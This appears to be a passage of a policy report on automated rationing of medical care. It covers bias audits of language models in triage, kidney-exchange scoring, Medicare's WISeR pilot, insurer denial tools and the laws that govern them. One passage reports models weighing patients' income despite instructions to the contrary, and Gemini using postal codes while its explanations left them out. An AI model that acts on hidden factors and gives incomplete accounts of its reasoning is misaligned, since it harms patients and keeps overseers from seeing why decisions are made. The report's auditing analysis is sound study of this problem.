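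Wong suspects the models assume poorer patients will struggle to get a follow-up appointment, which would make the emergency room the safer choice. That can be good advice for someone without a regular doctor. But these symptoms need urgent attention in anyone, so the better-off patients were the ones at risk of getting too little care.

The test covered only one set of symptoms. The sentence about the job in finance also mentioned private insurance, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. It also did not involve rationing, since sending one patient to hospital did not mean refusing another.

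In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of illnesses. They gave ten open models, which hospitals can download and run themselves, the records of 352 children's visits to an emergency department and asked them to rate each child's urgency on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one line of background and asked again, after telling the models to ignore such information unless it directly changed the clinical urgency.

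The comparison excluded one model because its ratings changed between runs on the same input. Among the other nine, a line about insurance, housing or the neighbourhood changed between 5 and 71 per cent of ratings. The least stable of the nine was a medical model, so medical training did not reliably make ratings more stable.

For two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, the researchers report results for richer and poorer families separately. In the original version, mentioning a high-income neighbourhood lowered the urgency rating in 14.5 per cent of cases and raised it in 1.7 per cent. Mentioning a low-income neighbourhood lowered the rating in 3.1 per cent and raised it in 8.5 per cent. As in Wong's test, children from poorer neighbourhoods tended to get more urgent ratings. For the other models, the totals combine richer and poorer families, so they show how often ratings changed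 but not which group was rated less urgent.

The most stable model was a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on emergency cases. When they added that a child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency level in every case, so its stability did not come simply from ignoring new information.

### Building in the public's preferences

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on a model's existing preferences could try to build in the public's preferences instead. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) does this for software that arranges kidney swaps, in which patients exchange donors who are willing but incompatible with them. The software looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and the researchers wanted public preferences to decide between combinations that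 may tie.

One hundred people were first asked to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Most did not find race acceptable to consider. Age was the most popular fact to consider, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking, and then general health. Dependants had 18 mentions in favour and 5 against, and contribution to society had only 7 in favour and 3 against.

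The researchers kept the top three and dropped the rest because few people had mentioned them. The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* says instead that they left out dependants because people disagreed. Either way, the survey showed that few people thought of contribution unprompted, not that people rejected it.

The researchers then described eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and with or without a past skin cancer. They asked 289 people to choose between every possible pair, which produced 8,092 choices. From these they estimated a score for each kind of patient, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

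probability of choosing patient i over patient j = score of i ÷ (score of i + score of j)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with a past skin cancer scored 0.236. The formula predicts that about 81 per cent of people (1 ÷ 1.236) would choose the healthier patient. A 70-year-old frequent drinker with a past skin cancer scored 0.003.

Suppose two patients could each take part in a swap with the same third pair, but only one can. Either choice allows two transplants, so the software picks the patient with the higher score. It would never give up a transplant to help a higher-scoring patient.

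Even this limited use of the scores had large effects in simulations. The software matched about 62 per cent of patients with or without the scores, but with them it matched the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with numbers between 0.993 and 1 that kept the same ranking. So if officials used economic contribution only to break ties in such a system, giving it a tiny weight would not protect patients who rank low.

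Dickerson and colleagues later gave the same pairs of patients to language models. The models matched people's choices of the two most favoured and two least favoured kinds of patient, but several gave more weight to drinking than to age, whereas people generally gave more weight to age. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts.

Fine-tuning made models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58 per cent of further choices by the same people before this training and 77 per cent after it, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The fine-tuned models also learned to toss coins, but mostly when people had made a definite choice.

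People's own preferences may be too unstable for a model to copy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers gave people choices about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Some people's answers changed even though the relevant facts stayed the same. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two participants changed their minds about whether dependants should count when the researchers asked for their reasons. A model trained on people's first answers would preserve views that some of them gave up after brief reflection.

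Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real kidney exchange. They wanted doctors, patients and donors to help decide which facts should count and how much.

### Giving a model a different objective

In these tests, models did not consistently favour productive patients. They gave working hours more weight than people did, but their choices often shifted towards carers and poorer patients. Many models chose at random when patients' medical prospects were equal. Patients could not rely on these tendencies for protection, because whoever runs a model can change its behaviour.

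An operator could instruct a model to prioritize the patient with the higher predicted economic contribution. Wong's results suggest that a one-sentence instruction can have a large effect, though the effect varies between models. The operator could also fine-tune a model on examples in which the higher earner is always chosen. A few thousand examples were enough to change how models chose between kidney patients, and a fixed rule should be easier to learn than the conflicting choices of 132 people.

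None of these studies tested whether a model would follow such an instruction. Some models might object, given how unfair they rated allocation by past behaviour. But once another system has produced the forecasts, the operator can rank the patients with a spreadsheet instead of a language model.

A language model might also fail to apply the operator's rule consistently. The models Gibson and colleagues tested responded to income despite an instruction to focus on clinical facts, and Gemini responded to postal codes without mentioning them. A hospital that told a model to rank patients by predicted economic contribution could get a ranking that also depended on where patients lived, without the model's explanations mentioning it.

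## Automated denial of care in American health insurance

American insurers use AI when deciding whether to pay for patients' treatment. Their systems assess coverage, meaning whether the insurance pays for a treatment, and medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs it. Many of the patients are retired, and a ranking by economic contribution would put most of them near the bottom, but the systems do not predict earnings or assess a patient's worth to society.

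Automated denial systems matter to the scenario because a ranking of patients takes effect only when someone refuses treatment to those at the bottom. American insurers have used software for years to refuse payment on a large scale.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the plans and often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient has it. Traditional Medicare required this for only a few services until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It could affect 6.4 million people,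 according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

The pilot applies to 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay, according to an August presentation by Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor, in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). WISeR therefore mostly affects pain and disability, whereas the patients in the opening case will die without treatment.

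CMS hired a different technology company for each state, and TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists all six companies. A doctor in Washington who wants to give a patient a spinal injection, for example, sends a request and the patient's medical records to Virtix Health, which uses AI to help check the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains that the AI can approve a request but cannot refuse one. A human clinician has to review every refusal, and the contractor is supposed to answer within three days.

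If the contractor refuses, the doctor can send more documents or ask to speak to one of its physicians. The doctor can also bill Medicare anyway, but should expect it to reject the claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that Medicare will then also reject claims for certain related services, or take back payments already made for them. The formal appeal is against the rejected claim, so it comes only after the patient has had the treatment. Someone therefore has to risk paying for the injection before anyone can rule on the appeal.

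### How CMS pays the contractors

CMS pays each contractor a percentage of the savings it attributes to that contractor's work, up to 20 per cent, according to Terzo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS bases this calculation on requests that do not lead to a paid claim. By contrast, CMS pays the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

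Two rules are meant to discourage bad refusals. A contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS pays less to contractors with low quality scores, which reflect how fast and accurate their decisions are. But documents obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, show that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

A hypothetical example shows how weak these deterrents could be. Suppose each refused treatment would have cost $1,000 and the contractor keeps 20 per cent, or $200. A careful contractor that makes 1,000 justified refusals earns $200,000. A careless one that also makes 200 unjustified refusals earns another $40,000. If patients appeal one in ten of the unjustified refusals and win four-fifths of those appeals, the careless contractor loses payment for 16 cases, or $3,200. A 10 per cent quality penalty then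 reduces its total from $236,800 to about $213,000, still about $13,000 more than the careful contractor earns. The careless contractor would earn less if doctors successfully resubmitted many of the requests, or if CMS withheld its pay altogether.

A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that contractors "are prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates" and that safeguards remove any incentive to refuse appropriate care. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) says the contractors are in effect paid according to how many procedures they deny. CMS is right that a contractor gets no bonus for refusing a particular percentage of requests, but each refusal that stands adds to the savings, and so to the contractor's pay.

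The government has a stronger case for checking treatments at all. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* cites a CMS estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on unnecessary or inappropriate services. Such services can also expose patients to needless risk. Even Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher who criticizes the pilot, explains the reasoning behind it in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026), noting that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives doctors a financial reason to order more.

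Medicare's WISeR program is meant to counter doctors' financial incentive to overtreat by giving contractors a financial incentive to refuse care. There is no reason to expect the two incentives to cancel out, because doctors' pay depends on local prices and contractors' pay depends on what they can refuse. CMS could check for waste without giving contractors this incentive by paying them a fixed fee for each review, whatever they decide.

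### Delays and refusals in the released records

EFF asked CMS for records about WISeR in January 2026 and sued in March after receiving none. It published about 1,000 pages on 8 September and more than 800 further pages on 27 October. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first set.

The first batch shows that contractors missed the three-day limit on many requests in the early months. EFF and Terzo both report that one request went unanswered for 83 days, but they disagree about the number of refusals. EFF, citing a status report of 30 March, says two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Terzo, drawing on the same release, gives 5,944 refusals by two contractors. Neither explains the difference, so the safest conclusion is that two contractors refused thousands of requests.

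Refusal rates also seem to have varied widely between states. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in those three months, according to EFF. In August, Innovaccer reported approving about 80 per cent of cases in Ohio. It had logged 45,000 cases since May and dismissed about 22 per cent of them, for example because the service was outside the pilot, so the 80 per cent presumably excludes them. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the Texas contractor, Cohere Health, approved about 62 per cent of requests at first submission and 84 per cent after physician review.

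These figures cover different periods and may count different things, so they cannot show which contractor was strictest. Doctors in one state may also submit more unjustified requests than doctors in another. But a large gap between contractors applying similar coverage rules would be a good reason to check whether a patient's chance of approval depends on which company reviews the request.

The October batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. The table is based on Hanson's account of those letters.

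| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On 6 February, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | By late February, it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
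| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed an extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that later in the year CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. Virtix says its average response time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. Some waits could still be very long despite the low average.

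*Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports lawmakers' complaint that the official response times leave out the wait for a tracking number. One Ohio provider described waiting more than six weeks for one. A contractor could therefore officially meet the three-day limit even when the patient has waited for weeks.

Some of the trouble came from a rushed launch. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone, so the company said it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready. This protected patients from the software's faults but risked payments for some unnecessary procedures.

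### What happened to patients

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had for years driven two and a half hours every three months for a spinal injection. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that when Curry arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about his pain, but he hadn't gone.

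Ohio doctors who answered a feedback survey in March described patients crying in pain while they waited. One doctor had three patients waiting for a procedure to repair spinal fractures. The Seattle Times' *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026) reports similar delays and refusals in Washington.

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Cantwell's office, includes the results of the Washington State Hospital Association's April survey of 16 hospitals. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to be approved, and hospitals had hired extra staff for the paperwork. The evidence may be skewed because Cantwell opposes the pilot, hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses procedures, and people with a complaint are more likely to fill in a feedback form. The accounts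 are still credible evidence of delay because they match CMS's own letters, but they cannot show how many patients went without care they needed.

The first independent study has the same limitation. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the University of Minnesota found significant declines in use of the services that WISeR covers. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they could not tell whether the missing care was needed. The decline could support CMS, if doctors had been ordering too many procedures, or the program's critics, if patients were giving up. To find out which happened, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without care and measure their pain, mobility and later medical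 care.

### The attempt to end the pilot

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching the WISeR pilot was a rule under a law that lets Congress review new regulations, so CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it (decision reproduced in congress.wiki, 2026). GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the contractors.

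Senators then tried to repeal the pilot, but the attempt failed 46 to 50 on a party-line vote in July, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR a month earlier, but that bill stalled. In early December 2026 the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, and Congress could use the next spending bill to stop it.

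CMS may also expand the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, air ambulances and MRI scans among the services CMS might add. EFF points out that some of these would need much faster decisions than the current services do, and the contractors have struggled to answer even non-urgent requests on time.

### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict forecast

WISeR's contractors check whether a treatment meets existing rules. A tool called nH Predict is closer to the scenario, because it makes predictions about individual patients. Insurers have used it for older people who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. It compares each patient with records of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

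In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They accuse it of using nH Predict to override doctors' judgement. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and that his family then spent more than $12,000 a month on his care for about a year.

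*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients’ rehab care*, by Casey Ross and Bob Herman (STAT, 2023), describes how this might have worked. Ross and Herman found that managers set case workers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, and later within 1 per cent, which is less than five hours on a 20-day forecast.

Holding patients to a predicted length of care would turn an average into a limit. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 14, 17, 20 and 29 days of care. Their average is 18 days, so a forecast of 18 days for each would correctly predict the group's total. But if the insurer stops paying after 18 days, one patient loses 2 days of necessary care and another loses 11. The days left unused by the three who recover sooner don't go to the other two.

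The insurer's records would show stays of about 18 days for patients who went home when payment stopped, so the forecast could seem correct, as in Fleck's cancer example.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what support a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. *Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by staff of a US Senate subcommittee, found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account but doesn't show that the tool's forecasts caused it.

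The complaint's best-known figure is the 90 per cent error rate it alleges for nH Predict, based on the reversal of more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed. It also estimates that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If so, the error rate is based on about two refusals in every thousand, probably including many of the clearest mistakes, and is weak evidence about the rest.

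In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and failed to act in good faith, because the plan's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The central question is therefore who made the decisions, so UnitedHealth could lose even if nH Predict's forecasts were usually right.

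The two sides were still exchanging evidence in spring 2026. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* says UnitedHealth had until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the tool, although it calls the case *Barrows*, the name of a similar lawsuit against the insurer Humana. The documents could show how often staff departed from the tool's forecast and what happened to those who did.

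### Human review in 1.2 seconds

A requirement for human review doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the file. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the ProPublica reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, described a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system compared the procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairings that weren't on the company's list. Doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches.

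Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors could not have made a medical judgement about each patient in that time, so their approval was a formality.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for routine tests. The patients had already been treated, so the refusals left them or their doctors with a bill but did not stop the treatment. But the case shows that a person can sign a denial with almost no review, even when the software is simple.

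The Texas figures from WISeR are more encouraging. Out of 100 requests, 62 were approved at first and 22 more after physician review, so more than half of the 38 not approved at first were eventually approved. Physician review there does seem to change outcomes, unless most of the later approvals came from doctors sending in missing documents. Still, 22 patients in 100 had to wait for an approval they eventually received.

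EFF notes that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. Under WISeR's rules, a clinician may know that the AI did not approve a request, which could suggest that the request is flawed. CMS could test for this influence by mixing in requests that the AI had approved, without telling clinicians which were which. If clinicians refused far fewer requests of the same kind when they could not see the AI's decision, its recommendations would be influencing them.

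### Why successful appeals leave most mistakes in place

According to figures that Terzo links to, Medicare Advantage plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed one in ten of those refusals and won about four in five of the appeals.

A former insurance executive found, from limited data, that patients appealed only 7 per cent of refused claims and won two-thirds of those appeals, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* cites a 2018 federal report in which 75 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage were overturned.

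Whether the appeals system corrects an insurer's mistakes depends mostly on the refusals that nobody appeals, so successful appeals alone don't prove that it does. At the 2024 rates, patients appeal 100 of every 1,000 refusals and win 80 of those appeals, while the other 900 refusals stand without review. In the table, every successful appeal counts as a corrected mistake and every failed one as a sound decision, while the number of mistakes among the other 900 varies.

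| Share of unappealed refusals that were mistaken | Mistakes left standing | Mistakes corrected | Share of all mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| 40% | 360 | 80 | 18% |
| 10% | 90 | 80 | 47% |

The first row applies the error rate of appealed refusals to unappealed ones. That rate is probably too high, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But appeals corrected most of the mistakes only if fewer than about 9 per cent of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

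Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends documents missing from the original request. In those cases the reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the available evidence. The patient still needed the treatment, and a patient whose doctor never sent the missing documents would go without it.

People with strong cases may still not appeal because they are too ill, don't understand the refusal letter, or can't pay for care while they wait. Zyter had sent no decision letters by late February, so its patients may not have known there was anything to dispute. The House Democrats have asked CMS for figures on WISeR's appeals, which would help show whether the rule that takes back a contractor's payment has much effect.

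### Refusals based on a contribution score

If a health system hired contractors on WISeR's terms to rank patients by predicted economic contribution, refusing one patient a donated liver would save nothing, because the liver would go to someone else. But if the system were limiting the number of courses of an expensive drug, each refusal could save the whole price. A contractor paid 20 per cent of the savings would earn $80,000 for refusing a $400,000 treatment. It would gain from low forecasts of patients' contributions, and could produce them by leaving out unpaid work, as most employment records already do.

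The threat of losing that payment on appeal would be weaker than in WISeR. A patient who needs a spinal injection can produce a scan and point to a published coverage rule. The carer in the opening case could correct a wrong date in a work history but could not prove that a forecast of the next twenty years was wrong, so the contractor would rarely have to give the money back.

Human review would also achieve less if patients were scored by predicted economic contribution. Doctors can judge whether a patient's symptoms justify an injection, and staff who work with nH Predict can at least see whether a patient is able to walk, but neither group is trained to forecast wages. A doctor who spent an hour on the engineer's and the carer's files could confirm that both were ill but would still have little basis for changing either score.

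WISeR's main protection could put low-scoring patients at a further disadvantage. If the software may approve patients but only a person may refuse them, patients with high scores get treatment immediately, while those with low scores wait for a reviewer. For a patient with chronic back pain, that can mean weeks of suffering. A patient with a month to live would die long before an 83-day wait ended, and the case would not appear in the refusal rate because nobody had formally refused treatment.

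## Safeguards against automated denial of life-saving treatment

Lawmakers have written rules for each step of an automated treatment decision. Officials choose what the system will score, developers build and test it, and if it refuses treatment, a doctor may review the decision and the patient may appeal. Most of the rules are meant to catch mistakes, and only a few limit whether a system may consider a patient's earnings.

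### What a system may score

Discrimination law is the most widespread limit, but the main American and British laws do not list earnings as a protected characteristic. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a longer list, which also leaves out income and occupation. A hospital that treated an engineer before a carer because the engineer earned more would not directly break either law.

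The ranking's effects could still be unlawful. Women, older people and disabled people would tend to have lower forecasts, and the Equality Act covers rules that put such groups at a disadvantage without naming them. A health service could defend the ranking as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and a court would have to decide whether extra tax revenue justifies letting some patients die. American patients have weaker protection because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects.

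Sweden has the clearest rule against rationing treatment by predicted economic contribution. Vahlne Westerhäll's *Equality Within Medical Care* explains that parliament adopted three principles for setting priorities in 1997, ranked in this order: human dignity, need and solidarity, and cost-effectiveness. The human dignity principle holds that people have value because they are human, whatever they own or do, and that everyone has the same right to care regardless of talent, social status or income. A Swedish hospital could not justify such rationing on grounds of economic efficiency, because human dignity ranks above cost-effectiveness.

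The principle has been less effective in practice. *Prioriteringar i vården*, the final report of the Swedish government delegation Prioriteringsdelegationen, says that the people running and providing care at first knew little about the rules, though awareness later grew. In *Människovärde i medicinsk etik*, Juth (2025) points out that medical ethicists give "human dignity" several incompatible meanings.

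In March 2020, Sweden's health board issued guidelines for intensive care during the pandemic. They gave the highest priority to severely ill patients expected to live more than a year and, within that group, to those expected to live longest. Vahlne Westerhäll considers such forecasts largely speculative and doubts that they fit the 1997 rules, under which age itself should not matter. Swedish law does not let patients appeal individual decisions about their care, so they had little recourse.

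Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), ordered parliament to protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. The court accepted ranking patients by their chance of surviving the immediate illness, because this does not involve judging what a life is worth. It warned that ranking by long-term survival would regularly put people with a shorter life expectancy last, and would aim to maximise years of life instead of saving the patient. It also held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, although lawmakers may set criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

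The judges did not discuss earnings. But their reasoning would make it hard to defend ranking patients by economic contribution, because predicted earnings over twenty years have even less to do with surviving the immediate illness than life expectancy does.

Germany's parliament wrote the short-term survival test into law in 2022, and the court struck that law down in 2025. The judges held that the power to regulate triage belongs to the German states, the Library of Congress reports in *Germany* (2025). They did not rule on whether the criteria were acceptable. The duty to protect disabled people still stands, and the states can pass similar laws. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules immediately. The 2022 law covered only intensive care shortages caused at least partly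 by an infectious disease, so it would not have applied to a scarce cancer drug.

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025, and the ban would probably cover rationing medical care by patients' predicted economic contribution. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to them being treated worse. This disadvantage must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

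The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count income, profession, employment and health as personal characteristics, even when a system has only predicted them. A hospital would seem to meet every condition for prohibition if it ran years of a carer's tax and employment records through a model and refused the carer treatment because of the result.

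The Commission gives the example of a public labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who gets help finding work, using data on chronic illness and addiction. It considers this unacceptable because those data have no apparent connection with the purpose. A hospital that allocated treatment by employment history would do the reverse, using data about work to make a decision about health. It could not avoid the ban by adding a doctor to the process if the score still played a sufficiently important role, or by buying the score from another company.

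The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring does not cover scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose under laws that specify the relevant data and keep any worse treatment justified and proportionate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that insurance risk scoring can qualify. A government might try to use this exception through a law declaring earnings relevant to treatment. That law would have to comply with the rest of EU law, and the courts would decide whether the exception applied, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The ban also applies only to AI, so it would not stop a committee like Seattle's from weighing patients' incomes without AI.

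### Why removing a factor may change little

Deleting patients' earnings from the data achieves little if the system can infer them from other facts. Postcode, education, insurance history and missed appointments all carry information about a patient's work and income.

The German court found a similar problem in the recommendations doctors used during the pandemic. Under these recommendations, doctors could not give patients lower priority because of a disability, but they were supposed to consider frailty and other illnesses. Many disabled people need help with daily life, so they may score as frailer on a frailty scale even when they have a good chance of surviving the immediate illness.

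An auditor can test whether a system directly uses a factor by changing only that factor in a patient's record. If a patient who works as a carer ranks higher when the occupation is changed to "engineer", the system is using occupation. Researchers have tested language models this way, with invented details about patients' jobs, insurance and homes. The method misses proxies for occupation, such as postcode and insurance history, which would probably also differ for a real engineer.

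The auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict the deleted fact from the remaining data. Suppose 60 per cent of patients have paid jobs, so that guessing "employed" every time would be right 60 per cent of the time. If a separate model given only the remaining data is right 88 per cent of the time, those data still reveal who has a job. This does not prove that the ranking uses the information, since a system may not use much of the data it receives.

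An auditor needs to compare approval rates among patients with the same medical need. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same diagnosis, stage of disease and chance of recovery. The system approves 420 of the 600 with jobs (70 per cent) and 200 of the 400 without (50 per cent). Differences in recorded illness cannot explain this gap of 20 percentage points. If developers retrain the system without postcodes and the gap falls to 5 points, the use of postcodes caused most of it.

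Even this comparison depends on accurate medical records. If people without jobs see doctors less often, their records may make them look healthier than they are, and the gap in treatment between equally sick patients will be larger than the audit shows.

Removing a proxy can also do harm. Missed appointments may reflect an inflexible job or a relative who needs care, but they may also predict that a patient will not take the drugs that keep a transplant working. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether this information is useful enough to keep.

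### Checking a system before and after launch

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for health care, or if it sorts emergency patients. Developers of these systems must manage risks, test them before release, check their data for bias and let people oversee and override the results. Public bodies must assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

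None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the ban on social scoring.

Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but those for private organisations have no final deadline. A company could sell an emergency triage system to private hospitals in November 2027 and avoid the duties indefinitely by making no significant changes to its design.

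The duties have other gaps. Developers of these systems will mostly certify their own compliance. The Act may not cover the software a private insurer uses to approve treatment, because the Act's entry on health insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing.

The main American rule, issued under section 1557, already bars hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include tools that determine eligibility for care or analyse medical necessity, whether they are software or paper flowcharts. A federal court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remain in force.

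The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Its weakness is that a tool can discriminate without using any of these inputs. Such a search would have missed the extra-care algorithm that put Black patients at a disadvantage without using race, and it could also miss a system based on wages and postcodes. Discriminating through such a system would still be unlawful, but someone would first have to discover the effect.

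An audit that compares approval rates between groups needs enough patients to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose a system approves 70 per cent of patients with jobs and 60 per cent of equally ill patients without jobs. With 200 patients in each group, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about nine points, so the gap is probably real. With 40 in each group, the margin is about 21 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Few hospitals ration the same life-saving treatment among hundreds of patients a year, so a regulator would have to combine results from several hospitals.

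The auditor also has to know which group each patient belongs to, and European privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. The 2026 regulation allows more organisations to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions.

A trial before launch can find mistakes before they harm anyone. A hospital could run a new system alongside its existing method for several months without acting on the results, while doctors examined every patient whom the two methods would treat differently. Developers can also test the system on pairs of invented patients. Testing a pair who differed only in having cancer would have revealed the British liver score's error about cancer patients before its launch.

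American law does not generally require such trials for insurers' software. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software, but a 2016 law excludes software that determines eligibility for health benefits.

Publishing the criteria lets patients, doctors and journalists help check them. Private Medicare Advantage plans must publish any coverage criteria they write themselves, along with the evidence behind them. Published criteria should include how much each factor counts.

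### Who makes the decision

Medicare Advantage rules that took effect in 2024 require plans to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to assist with these decisions but may not deny care based on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history. CMS later proposed rules specifically on AI but left them out of the final regulations in April 2025.

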